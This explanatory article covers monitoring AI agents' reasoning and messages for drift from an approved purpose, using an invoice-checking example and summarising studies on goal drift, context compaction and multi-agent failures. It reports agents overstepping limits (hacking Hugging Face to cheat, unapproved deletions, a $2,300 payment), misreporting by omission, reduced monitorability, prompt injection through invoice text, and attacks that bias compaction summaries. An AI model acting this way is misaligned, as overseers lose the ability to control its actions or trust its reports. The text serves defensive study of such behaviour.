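# Monitoring AI agents' stated reasoning and messages for drift from their approved purpose

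## What is being watched, and what counts as drift?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Most current agents write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act, and agents that share a job also send each other messages. The full record of a run, called the trace, consists of this reasoning and these messages, along with the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results. Monitoring for drift means reading the trace to check whether the agent is still working on the task its owners approved, within the limits they set.

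People do little of this reading themselves. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, the reasoning on a single problem can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), and a long task contains many such problems. Developers therefore use a monitor to score the trace for deviation. The monitor may be a second language model (a judge model), a smaller classifier or a statistical test. Its recall is the share of real deviations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of proper runs it flags by mistake.

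### The March invoices

Suppose a company sets three agents to check its March invoices. The finance manager writes down the approved purpose: report every mismatch above $500 between an invoice and its purchase order, never pay anything, and never edit a supplier's record. A coordinator agent receives this instruction and divides up the work. A matching agent compares the invoices with the purchase orders, and a reporting agent writes up the mismatches for the manager. All three share a login to the accounting system that can release payments and change suppliers' bank details, so only the agents' adherence to the instruction keeps them from doing either.

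### The agent loop

Each of these agents runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the outline is much the same in other agents. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

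An agent reasons before it replies and can reason again between tool calls. For example, the matching agent might write that an invoice is $640 over its purchase order and belongs in the report, then request the delivery note to make sure. The software fetches the note, and the agent considers its contents when it next reasons. A monitor can step in at any of these points, but it can block a tool call only if it reads the reasoning before the software carries out the call. If it reads the trace a day later, it can only raise an alarm.

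Everything the model works from sits in one growing document. Codex gives each message a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. System instructions rank highest, followed by the developer's messages, the user's, and the model's own earlier output. But the manager's instruction and the text of a supplier's invoice are still in the same prompt, a few thousand words apart.

That prompt cannot grow forever, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the agent works from that list from then on. This process is called context compaction. Bolin explains that in an early version, the model wrote an ordinary summary that a person could read. The current version also returns an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, and the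 customer cannot read it. If the manager gave the ban on editing records in an ordinary message at the start, the agent's later conduct may depend on how well compaction preserved the ban.

Delegation adds a further step between the manager and the work. When an agent hands part of its job to another agent (a subagent), it sends instructions, and the subagent starts its own loop with that message in its prompt. In the invoice example, the matching agent sees only the coordinator's version of the manager's instruction. An inter-agent message is any text or file by which one agent passes information or instructions to another, including a note in a shared folder. luna-shi, whose blog walks through Codex's source code, lists "cross-agent mailbox messages" among the things the loop has to handle, alongside tool calls and compaction. Agents may also communicate in places where nobody planned for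 it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model released that September, has a section on unintended agent-to-agent communication.

### Why read the reasoning at all?

A log of tool calls already records what an agent did. The best-known argument for reading its reasoning as well is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, several independent research groups and competing developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper built on experiments OpenAI published in March 2025, in which one language model read another's reasoning and flagged cheating on coding tasks.

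Korbak and colleagues' main argument concerns working memory. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. Information computed in a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the tokens that the model writes and then processes as input. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the written text at some point. They add that models learn from vast amounts of human writing and so tend to use this text much as people use language. They call the result the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, the model has to use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it.

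Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from the necessity of doing so on hard tasks, and they trust the propensity less. The distinction matters for the invoices because changing a supplier's bank details takes one tool call and hardly any thought, so a monitor meant to catch the change in advance relies mostly on the agent's habit of thinking aloud. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but they think many do, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

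When developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, they typically reward only the final answer, not the reasoning. The reasoning is therefore under less pressure to look acceptable, and it may contain intentions that do not appear in the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. They also point out that reasoning can reveal an unwanted goal before the model has taken any harmful action, which a log of actions cannot do.

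The paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "new and fragile", and much of the text explains why it is fragile. More reinforcement learning on outcomes alone could move the reasoning away from readable English. Developers might start to reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which could make it reflect the model's actual decisions less well. Training pressure on the final answers can also affect the reasoning, since the same network produces both. New architectures might let a model reason at length in its internal numbers without writing anything. A model that has learned that someone reads its reasoning might hide what matters. The paper therefore recommends CoT monitoring only as an addition to other safety measures. It also asks developers to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a stated property of the behaviour from what it is allowed to read, and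 to publish the results.

OpenAI has since done so, and the results bear the warning out. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model released just fourteen months after the position paper, reports "a substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The model's reasoning may still be useful to a monitor, but less so than that of its predecessors.

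### Who can read it

A model's developer can read its raw reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including chains of thought, among the protections around its internal development and use of such models.

Paying customers see much less. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for programmers who build on its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models provide it only on request. Customers always receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software passes back so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text from its customers and supplies a summary on request, and Google offers "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' reasoning. Anthropic has narrowed access over time.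 Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but for the later Claude 4 models, Anthropic told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Open-weight models work differently. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the complete reasoning of its own open-weight models, which its hosted models do not provide.

Developers have reasons beyond secrecy for showing users summaries instead of the full reasoning. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argued that reasoning should stay unrestricted so that monitors can learn from it. It added that such reasoning may be unfit to show to users, but that a separate model could summarise it for them. Korbak and colleagues noted that users who could read everything could report problems, but that developers might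 then feel pressed to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it unreliable as evidence. Their paper does not recommend for or against showing users the full reasoning.

Outside evaluators fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute received full reasoning from OpenAI for its tests, but according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked it to process that text only with OpenAI's models. The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

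If the company with the invoices rents its agents from one of these developers, it can normally inspect the tool calls and the messages between agents in full, but it sees only another model's summary of their reasoning. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an agent may reinterpret a limit in half a sentence, and a summary could omit that while reporting everything else accurately. Much of the published research on CoT monitoring assumes access to the raw text, so its results may not apply to a customer who has only summaries.

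### What counts as drift

Drift is an unauthorised change in an agent's aim, or in how it interprets its instructions, that takes it away from its approved purpose. The coordinator's aim drifts if it starts out reporting mismatches and ends up trying to make them disappear so that the March accounts close cleanly. Its interpretation drifts if it still intends only to report mismatches but comes to think the ban on editing supplier records covers only bank details, so that it may change addresses and contact names. Much larger departures have happened in practice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

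The words "without authorisation" matter because purposes can change for good reasons. If the manager lowers the threshold to $200 halfway through the run, an agent that begins to report $300 mismatches is doing its job, but a monitor that has only the original instruction will still flag it. Bolin notes that when a user changes Codex's permissions during a conversation, the software adds a new message and leaves the earlier one in place. A monitor for such an agent therefore has to work out which message applies at each step.

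Drift is a change in what an agent is working towards, so it differs from a single rule violation, which is an event in the log. The matching agent might mistype an identifier and overwrite a supplier's phone number while its reasoning, before and after, concerns only the report. That breaks a rule, and the company will want to know about it, but the agent's aim has not changed. Drift can also begin well before the first forbidden act. A coordinator whose reasoning has turned to making the accounts balance may spend an hour only reading files, and a check for forbidden actions will find nothing in that time.

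Outsiders can also plant instructions. A fraudster could add a line of small print to an invoice, instructing any AI system that processes it to replace the supplier's bank details. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works because the invoice's text enters the same prompt as the manager's instruction. Korbak and colleagues quote an example of the reasoning that can follow: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An agent that obeys has left its approved purpose, and a monitor should flag it. But the cause is an attack, and the remedy is to find the document and keep others like it out. Drift can arise without an attacker, from a long task, a lossy summary or a careless handover, and filtering incoming documents would not prevent it.

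In machine learning, "model drift" has long referred to a statistical problem. A classifier that learned to sort invoices from 2023 may make more errors in 2026 because suppliers have changed their layouts. The data have changed, but the classifier is the same and has no purpose of its own to depart from. Engineers detect this by tracking error rates or input statistics over thousands of cases, whereas an agent can drift from its approved purpose within a single run while its average performance looks normal. Korbak and colleagues use "drift" for reasoning that moves away from legible language. That makes it harder to see when an agent departs from its purpose, but either kind of drift can happen without the other.

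### What a monitor compares

The most direct check compares the agent's stated reasoning with its approved purpose. If the coordinator writes that the quickest way to clear a mismatch is to correct the supplier's record, a judge model given the manager's instruction can flag the sentence before any tool call follows. A false alarm at this point need not be a serious problem. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with a high false positive rate can be useful where the model can easily make another attempt. However, the check is only as good as the reasoning's faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the behaviour.

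A monitor needs to check the messages between agents as well as their reasoning. Suppose the coordinator tells the matching agent to "resolve all mismatches above $500", where the manager had written "report". The matching agent then reasons about how to resolve mismatches, and a monitor that compares this reasoning with the agent's immediate instructions will find that they agree. The change occurred in the coordinator's message, so the monitor can detect it only by comparing that message with the manager's original text.

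A monitor can also check an agent's statements, whether in its reasoning, its messages or its final report, against the log of tool calls. If the reporting agent writes that nobody changed a supplier record and the log contains two updates, something is wrong whatever the approved purpose was. This comparison can catch an agent whose reasoning and messages look impeccable, provided that the agent cannot alter the log. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave no false sentence to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. To catch omissions, the monitor also has to search the log for entries that the report should have mentioned.

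## How do aims and instructions shift during long tasks and between agents?

To measure drift, researchers need a task in which every action clearly counts for or against the assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated stock market. The agent plays a portfolio manager at a fictional firm, and its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then trades for a number of steps, each representing a quarter of a year. The stocks fall into two groups, each serving only one of the goals, so the researchers could score drift from the trades alone, without relying on what the models wrote about their aims.

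### Pressure and temporary goals

In the simplest test, four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) traded for 30 quarters while messages pushed them towards the other goal. News articles described rivals doing better, and stakeholders sent unhappy emails. Once an agent had traded against its goal, further articles praised the change. These messages induced the drift, though none directly instructed the agent to change its goal.

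The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Scores range from 0 to 1. Arike and colleagues repeated every test with 20 random seeds.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and ruled out the competing one, reduced drift significantly in every case.

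That difference makes the high scores harder to interpret. A manager who is told to maximise profit, and then hears from one stakeholder after another that the fund should pollute less, might reasonably conclude that the firm's wishes have changed. Some of the measured drift may likewise be a questionable reading of an ambiguous instruction.

In the harder test, agents had to change course. The researchers set low emissions as the real goal in the system prompt but instructed the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain value. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that value, return to the real goal and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. They always used the stronger prompt.

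All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 runs. But even Sonnet sometimes failed to sell everything it should have, and across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost nothing it shouldn't have but kept more and more of its old stocks. Drift through inaction is hard to monitor because the log has no entry for a sale the agent didn't make.

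Arike and colleagues also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of its run, and a judge model classified the answers. The models that drifted most in their trades were also the most likely to state the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs and Sonnet in none. Stated goals and trading behavior therefore drifted together in this simulation, but the agents had no particular reason to hide what they were doing.

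### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. They changed the score so that it described the agent's current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

Here A is the money in goal-aligned stocks, M the money in misaligned stocks and T the total budget. The score is 0 when the whole budget is in goal-aligned stocks and 1 when it is all in misaligned stocks. Unlike the earlier cumulative score, it returns to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

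With an explicit prompt and under similar pressure for 30 quarters, the newer models' drift stayed at or very near zero. Only GPT-4o mini drifted. This evidence alone might suggest that better models had solved the problem.

Menon and colleagues then gave newer models, as context, the full record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had each continue for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted direct pressure, continued to drift and usually drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting did better. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. When the inherited record contained a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 returned to zero drift within ten quarters.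 Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

Menon and colleagues induced the drift here too, first by pressuring GPT-4o mini and then by handing its record to the models they were testing. The pressure test also relied on a single GPT-4o mini run, so we cannot use it to estimate how often such a handover would go wrong. In a second simulation, agents ordered a hospital queue and were told to put insured patients first. Most models recovered from an inherited record, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably in the pressure test. Menon and colleagues suspect that ordering a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They also suggest that models may have their own preferences about whom to treat first.

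Handovers like this could plausibly happen outside a simulation. A company might switch to a better model halfway through a long job, or give a new agent the working notes of one that got stuck. The new agent's own test results would be a poor guide to how it behaves with the earlier agent's history in its context.

### A small instruction in a long record

One suspected cause of drift is the length of the task record. The manager's instruction about the March invoices takes up a few lines at the top, and after hundreds of tool calls the record is as long as a book. The model might then give the instruction less weight.

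Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instruction caused the drift by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. If distance were the cause, the scores should have stayed about the same, but they fell well below the original ones for every model, except for Haiku's inaction score. However, repeated tokens are easier to ignore than the text in a real record, which competes for the model's attention.

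Length may also matter more for prohibitions than for the main goal. *Governance Decay* (2026), a paper on how agents lose safety rules, cites an experiment by Gamage (2026) in which prohibitions weakened as a conversation grew. Gamage attributes this to diluted attention. OpenAI has also reported that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. The trading simulation could not have shown this effect clearly, because it scored agents on their main goal and gave them no separate list of prohibitions.

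### Imitation of earlier behaviour

A language model continues the text it has, so a record full of one kind of action makes more of the same likely. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced everything the agent had done at each step with the same meaningless sentence. An agent that copied the pattern would keep producing nonsense, fail to call its tools and receive the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

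Imitation would also explain why explicit prompts worked so well under simple pressure. An agent that starts with correct trades builds up a record of them, and copying that record keeps it on course. But copying causes trouble when the task calls for a change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. The models that kept the old goal had departed from their approved purpose, even though only the purpose had changed.

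The text an agent writes during a task may offer some protection against drift. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Sonnet made investments against its goal for the first time when it continued a record by GPT-4o mini. Arike and colleagues think that parts of Sonnet's reasoning help a model stay with the goal, but most of the individual differences were again not significant.

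A model's general obedience to its system prompt poorly predicted whether it would drift from a goal or switch goals when the system prompt changed. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the user message directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it had been among the models most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, but it had readily switched goals when the system prompt changed.

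### What a summary leaves out

Length and imitation act on a model that still has its instruction in the prompt. A compaction summary can drop the instruction altogether.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an email agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens the software compacted the conversation into a summary. A scripted message then prompted the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletions. Before compaction the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The inbox was a test environment, but nobody had pressed the agent to delete anything, and the instruction to wait was lost through ordinary summarisation.

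The summary had dropped the user's limit in 28 of those 30 sessions. It kept the limit in only 25 of the 100 sessions, but in most of the others the agent still deleted nothing. The summary can also change the task itself. In one session, it turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. This may be why repeating the limit in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13 but did not eliminate them.

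Wang and colleagues then inserted limits into long conversations and checked whether summaries kept them. On average, the summaries kept 17%. The best-performing summariser, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers built many of the conversations by joining unrelated ones, and a summariser could mistake an inserted limit for something irrelevant. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 limits they examined that software developers had written into real requests to coding agents. Extracting the limits before summarising and attaching them unchanged to the summary raised retention above 90% in the three main test settings.

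More capable models also lose limits when their context is compacted into summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other recent models on long programming and research tasks. On one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program it can run but whose source code it cannot see. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting a version that derives from the original or merely wraps it. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. The researchers forced compaction earlier than most agent software would, up to 28 times per run on average, but they did nothing to make the summaries omit the rules.

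For the two models with million-token context windows, task scores hardly changed with how often the software compacted the conversation. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agent's progress being stored in files on disk, which it can reread, while the rules exist only in the conversation. A developer who judges an agent by its finished work might therefore never notice that compaction had removed some of its rules. Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in records of real users working with coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

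The manager's instruction about the invoices has the same imbalance. "Report every mismatch above $500" describes what the agent must produce, and each new invoice it opens is a reminder of that task. The agent obeys "never pay anything" and "never edit a supplier's record" by not acting, so its work contains no reminder of them. If a summary drops one of these prohibitions, the agent has nowhere else to find it.

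An attacker can also exploit compaction. *Governance Decay* describes an attack that biases the summary to omit a legitimate rule. The agent may then behave just as it would if the summary had dropped the rule by accident, but the remedy is the same as for prompt injection.

### When a means becomes an end

Agents break large jobs into smaller aims, which researchers call instrumental goals because they matter only as steps toward the larger job. If a system adopts one of these goals as a permanent objective and loses track of the purpose it served, researchers call this intrinsification.

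An obstacle could trigger this. Suppose the matching agent needs a delivery note to confirm a mismatch, but the supplier's system keeps rejecting its request. The agent tries another address, a different file format and another contact. After 50 steps, its recent record is almost entirely about obtaining the note. The agent's tendency to imitate that record makes a 51st attempt more likely. If compaction happens then, the summary may well list "obtain the delivery note" as the current task and leave out the manager's limits. Changing the supplier's contact details to get the request through would then look like progress.

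The temporary-goal tests of Arike and colleagues provide indirect evidence that an agent that runs into difficulties can mistake a means for the end. Their agents pursued profit for the sake of a later goal, and after a long enough time, some of them kept pursuing it even though it had served its purpose. But the system prompt had told them to pursue profit, and they met no obstacles, so the tests do not show that difficulties cause an agent to make this mistake.

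### The telephone game

An agent that delegates work usually rewrites the instruction. Two groups have studied repeated rewriting with a version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open-weight models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One chain through Thai started with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, the fine had gone to a bus. By the hundredth, the story still had a vehicle, a heavy object and a sum of money, but the fine had become $50,000 in compensation, paid to a small car that had collided with a rock.

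A judge model split each version into single factual claims and checked them against the original. Translation chains through French lost little, but in chains that passed through four languages and mixed two models, only about 5% of the claims still held after ten rounds. Accuracy also fell steadily when the models only had to rephrase an English text and preserve its full meaning. Stricter prompts reduced the loss, as did a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random.

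In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested whether text changes in a particular direction as LLMs pass it along a chain. They ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, starting from 20 human-written texts. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text it received at each step. The researchers tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

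For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If the slope s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, texts end as they began, and if s is 0, they all end with the same value. When s is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text towards the value I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor, and 1 − s measures the strength of the pull. They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The pull was stronger in tasks that gave the models more freedom. It was weakest when they had to rephrase the text and strongest when they had to continue it.

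Testing only a single step could also mislead. In one comparison, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic. A developer who checks how well one agent passes on a message cannot assume that each agent in a chain of five will do the same.

In both studies, the distortion arose without anyone pushing the models towards a particular change, though the chains were artificial. Most of the models were small and are now old, and few companies pass an instruction through 50 agents. Neither group tested whether a prohibition survives. Their results do suggest that the sender's freedom affects how much a message changes, and a coordinator that divides up a job has a lot of freedom because it must decide what each recipient needs to know. Repeated compaction is a similar chain in which a model rewrites its own text,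 and Salle and colleagues saw rules disappear during it with much stronger models.

### Failures in teams of agents

Failures of this kind also occur during ordinary tasks, without anyone inducing them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces of real runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and developed their failure categories from 150 of them.

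Two of the categories, task derailment and reasoning-action mismatch, relate directly to drift. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring groups of agents, summarises the first as "deviation from the intended goal" and the second as "inconsistency between reasoning and behavior". *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, lists task derailment as 7.4% of failures, reasoning-action mismatch as 13.2%, and disobeying the task specification as 11.8%. Because these are shares of failures rather than of all runs, they do not show how often a team of agents goes off course.

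The categories also do not separate drift from incompetence. An agent that ignores a requirement may have reinterpreted it, lost track of it in a long conversation or never understood it. The mismatch category is more troubling for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning, because the reasoning can look faithful to the task while the agent does something else.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called AgentAsk that sorts faulty handoffs between agents into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a taxonomy for agents that debate an answer over several rounds, and its categories also help to detect failures early. Debating agents have repeated chances to correct one another, however, whereas an agent that receives only a delegated instruction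 may have nothing to check it against.

### "Never pay" after two handoffs

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that a firm requirement had weakened when one of its agents passed it to another, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. The invoice example shows how a rule could change completely in two such handoffs.

The manager wrote "never pay anything". The coordinator, which had to brief the matching agent on several points at once, shortened this to "avoid paying". The new wording still discourages payment, but the manager had ruled out every payment, and "avoid" allows one if there is a good enough reason.

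The matching agent then finds that a supplier will not send a delivery note until the company settles an overdue bill. It starts a subagent to collect missing documents and has to tell it what to do about bills. An instruction to avoid paying implies that payment is sometimes acceptable, so the matching agent fills in the missing condition by writing "pay if needed". The subagent needs the note, so it uses the shared login to pay $2,300, receives the document and reports that the task is complete.

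Each agent acted on a plausible reading of the text it had. The last message contradicts the manager's sentence, but even a monitor that compared each message with the one before it would find only two modest changes of wording and might let both through.

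## How is approved behaviour written down so that text can be compared with it?

A monitor would have caught the $2,300 payment if it had compared the subagent's instructions with the manager's original sentence. To make that comparison, it needs a reference, a record of the approved purpose that stays the same while the agents rephrase instructions to one another. The reference can take several forms, which a company can combine.

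| Reference | For the March invoices | Catches | Misses | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The manager's instruction | A change in the job itself, such as clearing mismatches when the manager asked for a report | Limits the manager took for granted | The user, for every task |
| A written policy or rubric | The company's rules for its accounts | Breaches of standing rules that a request doesn't repeat | Cases where the rules are silent or conflict | The department that owns the rules |
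| A list of permitted tools and data | Read access to invoices, orders and delivery notes | Any call to the payment function | Misuse of a permitted tool | The system's administrators |
| A state machine of allowed sequences | No payment without a manager's approval | Skipped or misplaced steps | Harmful content in a correct sequence | Engineers, working with the owners of the rules |
| A baseline from earlier approved runs | Records of the January and February checks | Unusual behaviour that breaks no rule | Faults that the earlier runs shared | Whoever runs the monitor, each time the work changes |

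### Requests and their unstated limits

The user's request is readily available, but users seldom mention what the agent should leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a casual request to clean up a folder that contains two project files, two obvious pieces of rubbish and an old backup with the only copy of some important credentials. An agent that deletes the backup along with the rubbish has arguably done what the user asked, so a monitor that has only the request has little basis for raising an alarm.

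Stating the limits also affects the agent's behaviour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks. When the researchers removed the statement of authorised scope from the prompt, the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that an explicit scope reduces violations. If the user forgets to write down a limit, the agent may therefore be more likely to overstep it, and the monitor has no text to compare with the action.

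*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, uses a fuller format. Each of its 600 tasks comes with the steps the request requires, the actions it withholds from the agents and one critical constraint. In the invoice example, the required steps would be to compare and report, the withheld actions would include payments and changes to supplier records, and the critical constraint might be "never pay anything". Filling this in would make the manager think about actions the original instruction didn't mention, such as emailing a supplier.

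### Lists of tools and rules about order

A list of permitted tools needs no interpretation while the agent runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves actions on the user's behalf, but most actions never reach it. According to Anthropic, a fixed list first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and users can add their own rules. The classifier handles cases that a list cannot settle, such as an agent rerunning a deployment command with an option to skip the safety check it had failed. A list that permits deployment commands would permit both attempts.

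Applying a written rule also requires knowing what each tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model use developers' descriptions of their tools to sort them into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where users banned a whole category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in it.

Restrictions inside the tools can make up for unclear rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined two customer-service policies from tau2-bench, a widely used benchmark. The retail policy had two gaps, but neither affected any task because the shop's tools rejected the calls that would have exploited them. The airline's tools left several eligibility decisions to the agent, and the gaps in its policy did matter. The company with the invoices could likewise give its agents a login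 that cannot release payments.

Other systems check the order of actions. In *Sapien* (2026), a developer writes the permitted sequences of tool calls as a pattern. The software allows a new call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could be the start of a permitted sequence or complete one. The pattern can carry values from one step to the next, so it could allow the matching agent to request a delivery note only for an invoice it has already opened. A language model judges any conditions the developer writes in ordinary words.

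Such checks can be very accurate when they can model the agent's actions. *Tether* (2026) infers a coding agent's actions from its calls to the operating system. For runs whose actions it could model, it reached 100% recall on two benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 2.3% to 5.0%.

Writing formal rules takes expertise, but FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can use rules translated from an instruction in ordinary language. The check is then exact, but the translation has to give every vague word a definite meaning, which may not be the one the manager intended.

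### MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these references in one design. Most of the team worked in model risk management at the bank Barclays, and many of the paper's examples come from finance.

MI9 starts by converting an agent's activity into a standard set of events. Cognitive events, such as `goal.set` or `memory.read`, record changes in the agent's plans. Action events record tool calls and other operations on the outside world, and coordination events record messages, new subagents and appeals to a human. Each event also carries the agent's identity and risk tier. A company needs an adapter to produce these events from its agent software, and how much the adapter can capture depends on that software. Where it can only wrap a model provider's interface, it captures mainly actions, so a change of goal may not produce an event.

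The events then drive finite-state machines, each of which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state only when a specified event occurs. Wang, Singhal and colleagues give the example of a bank transfer. The machine starts in an idle state and moves to "pending approval" when the agent invokes the transfer tool. If an agent with a manager's role approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the machine reaches its accepting state. Otherwise, it can report a violation. The rule prevents an unapproved transfer only if the software holds the transfer during those 60 seconds.

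The researchers say that events arriving late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. Their example casts doubt on this, because the machine would report a violation if the record of a genuine approval took more than 60 seconds to arrive.

These rules cannot catch a run in which every step is allowed but the overall pattern has changed. To detect such changes, MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because the same agent may properly behave differently in a different job. The baseline records how often the agent produces each type of event, which tools it uses and in what order. Statistical tests then compare a recent window of activity with the baseline for the current goal. In one of the paper's examples, a compliance agent raises fewer and fewer alerts while its stated goal remains "monitor trading thresholds". MI9 treats such a deviation as a risk factor that calls for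 closer monitoring or human review, not as a violation in itself.

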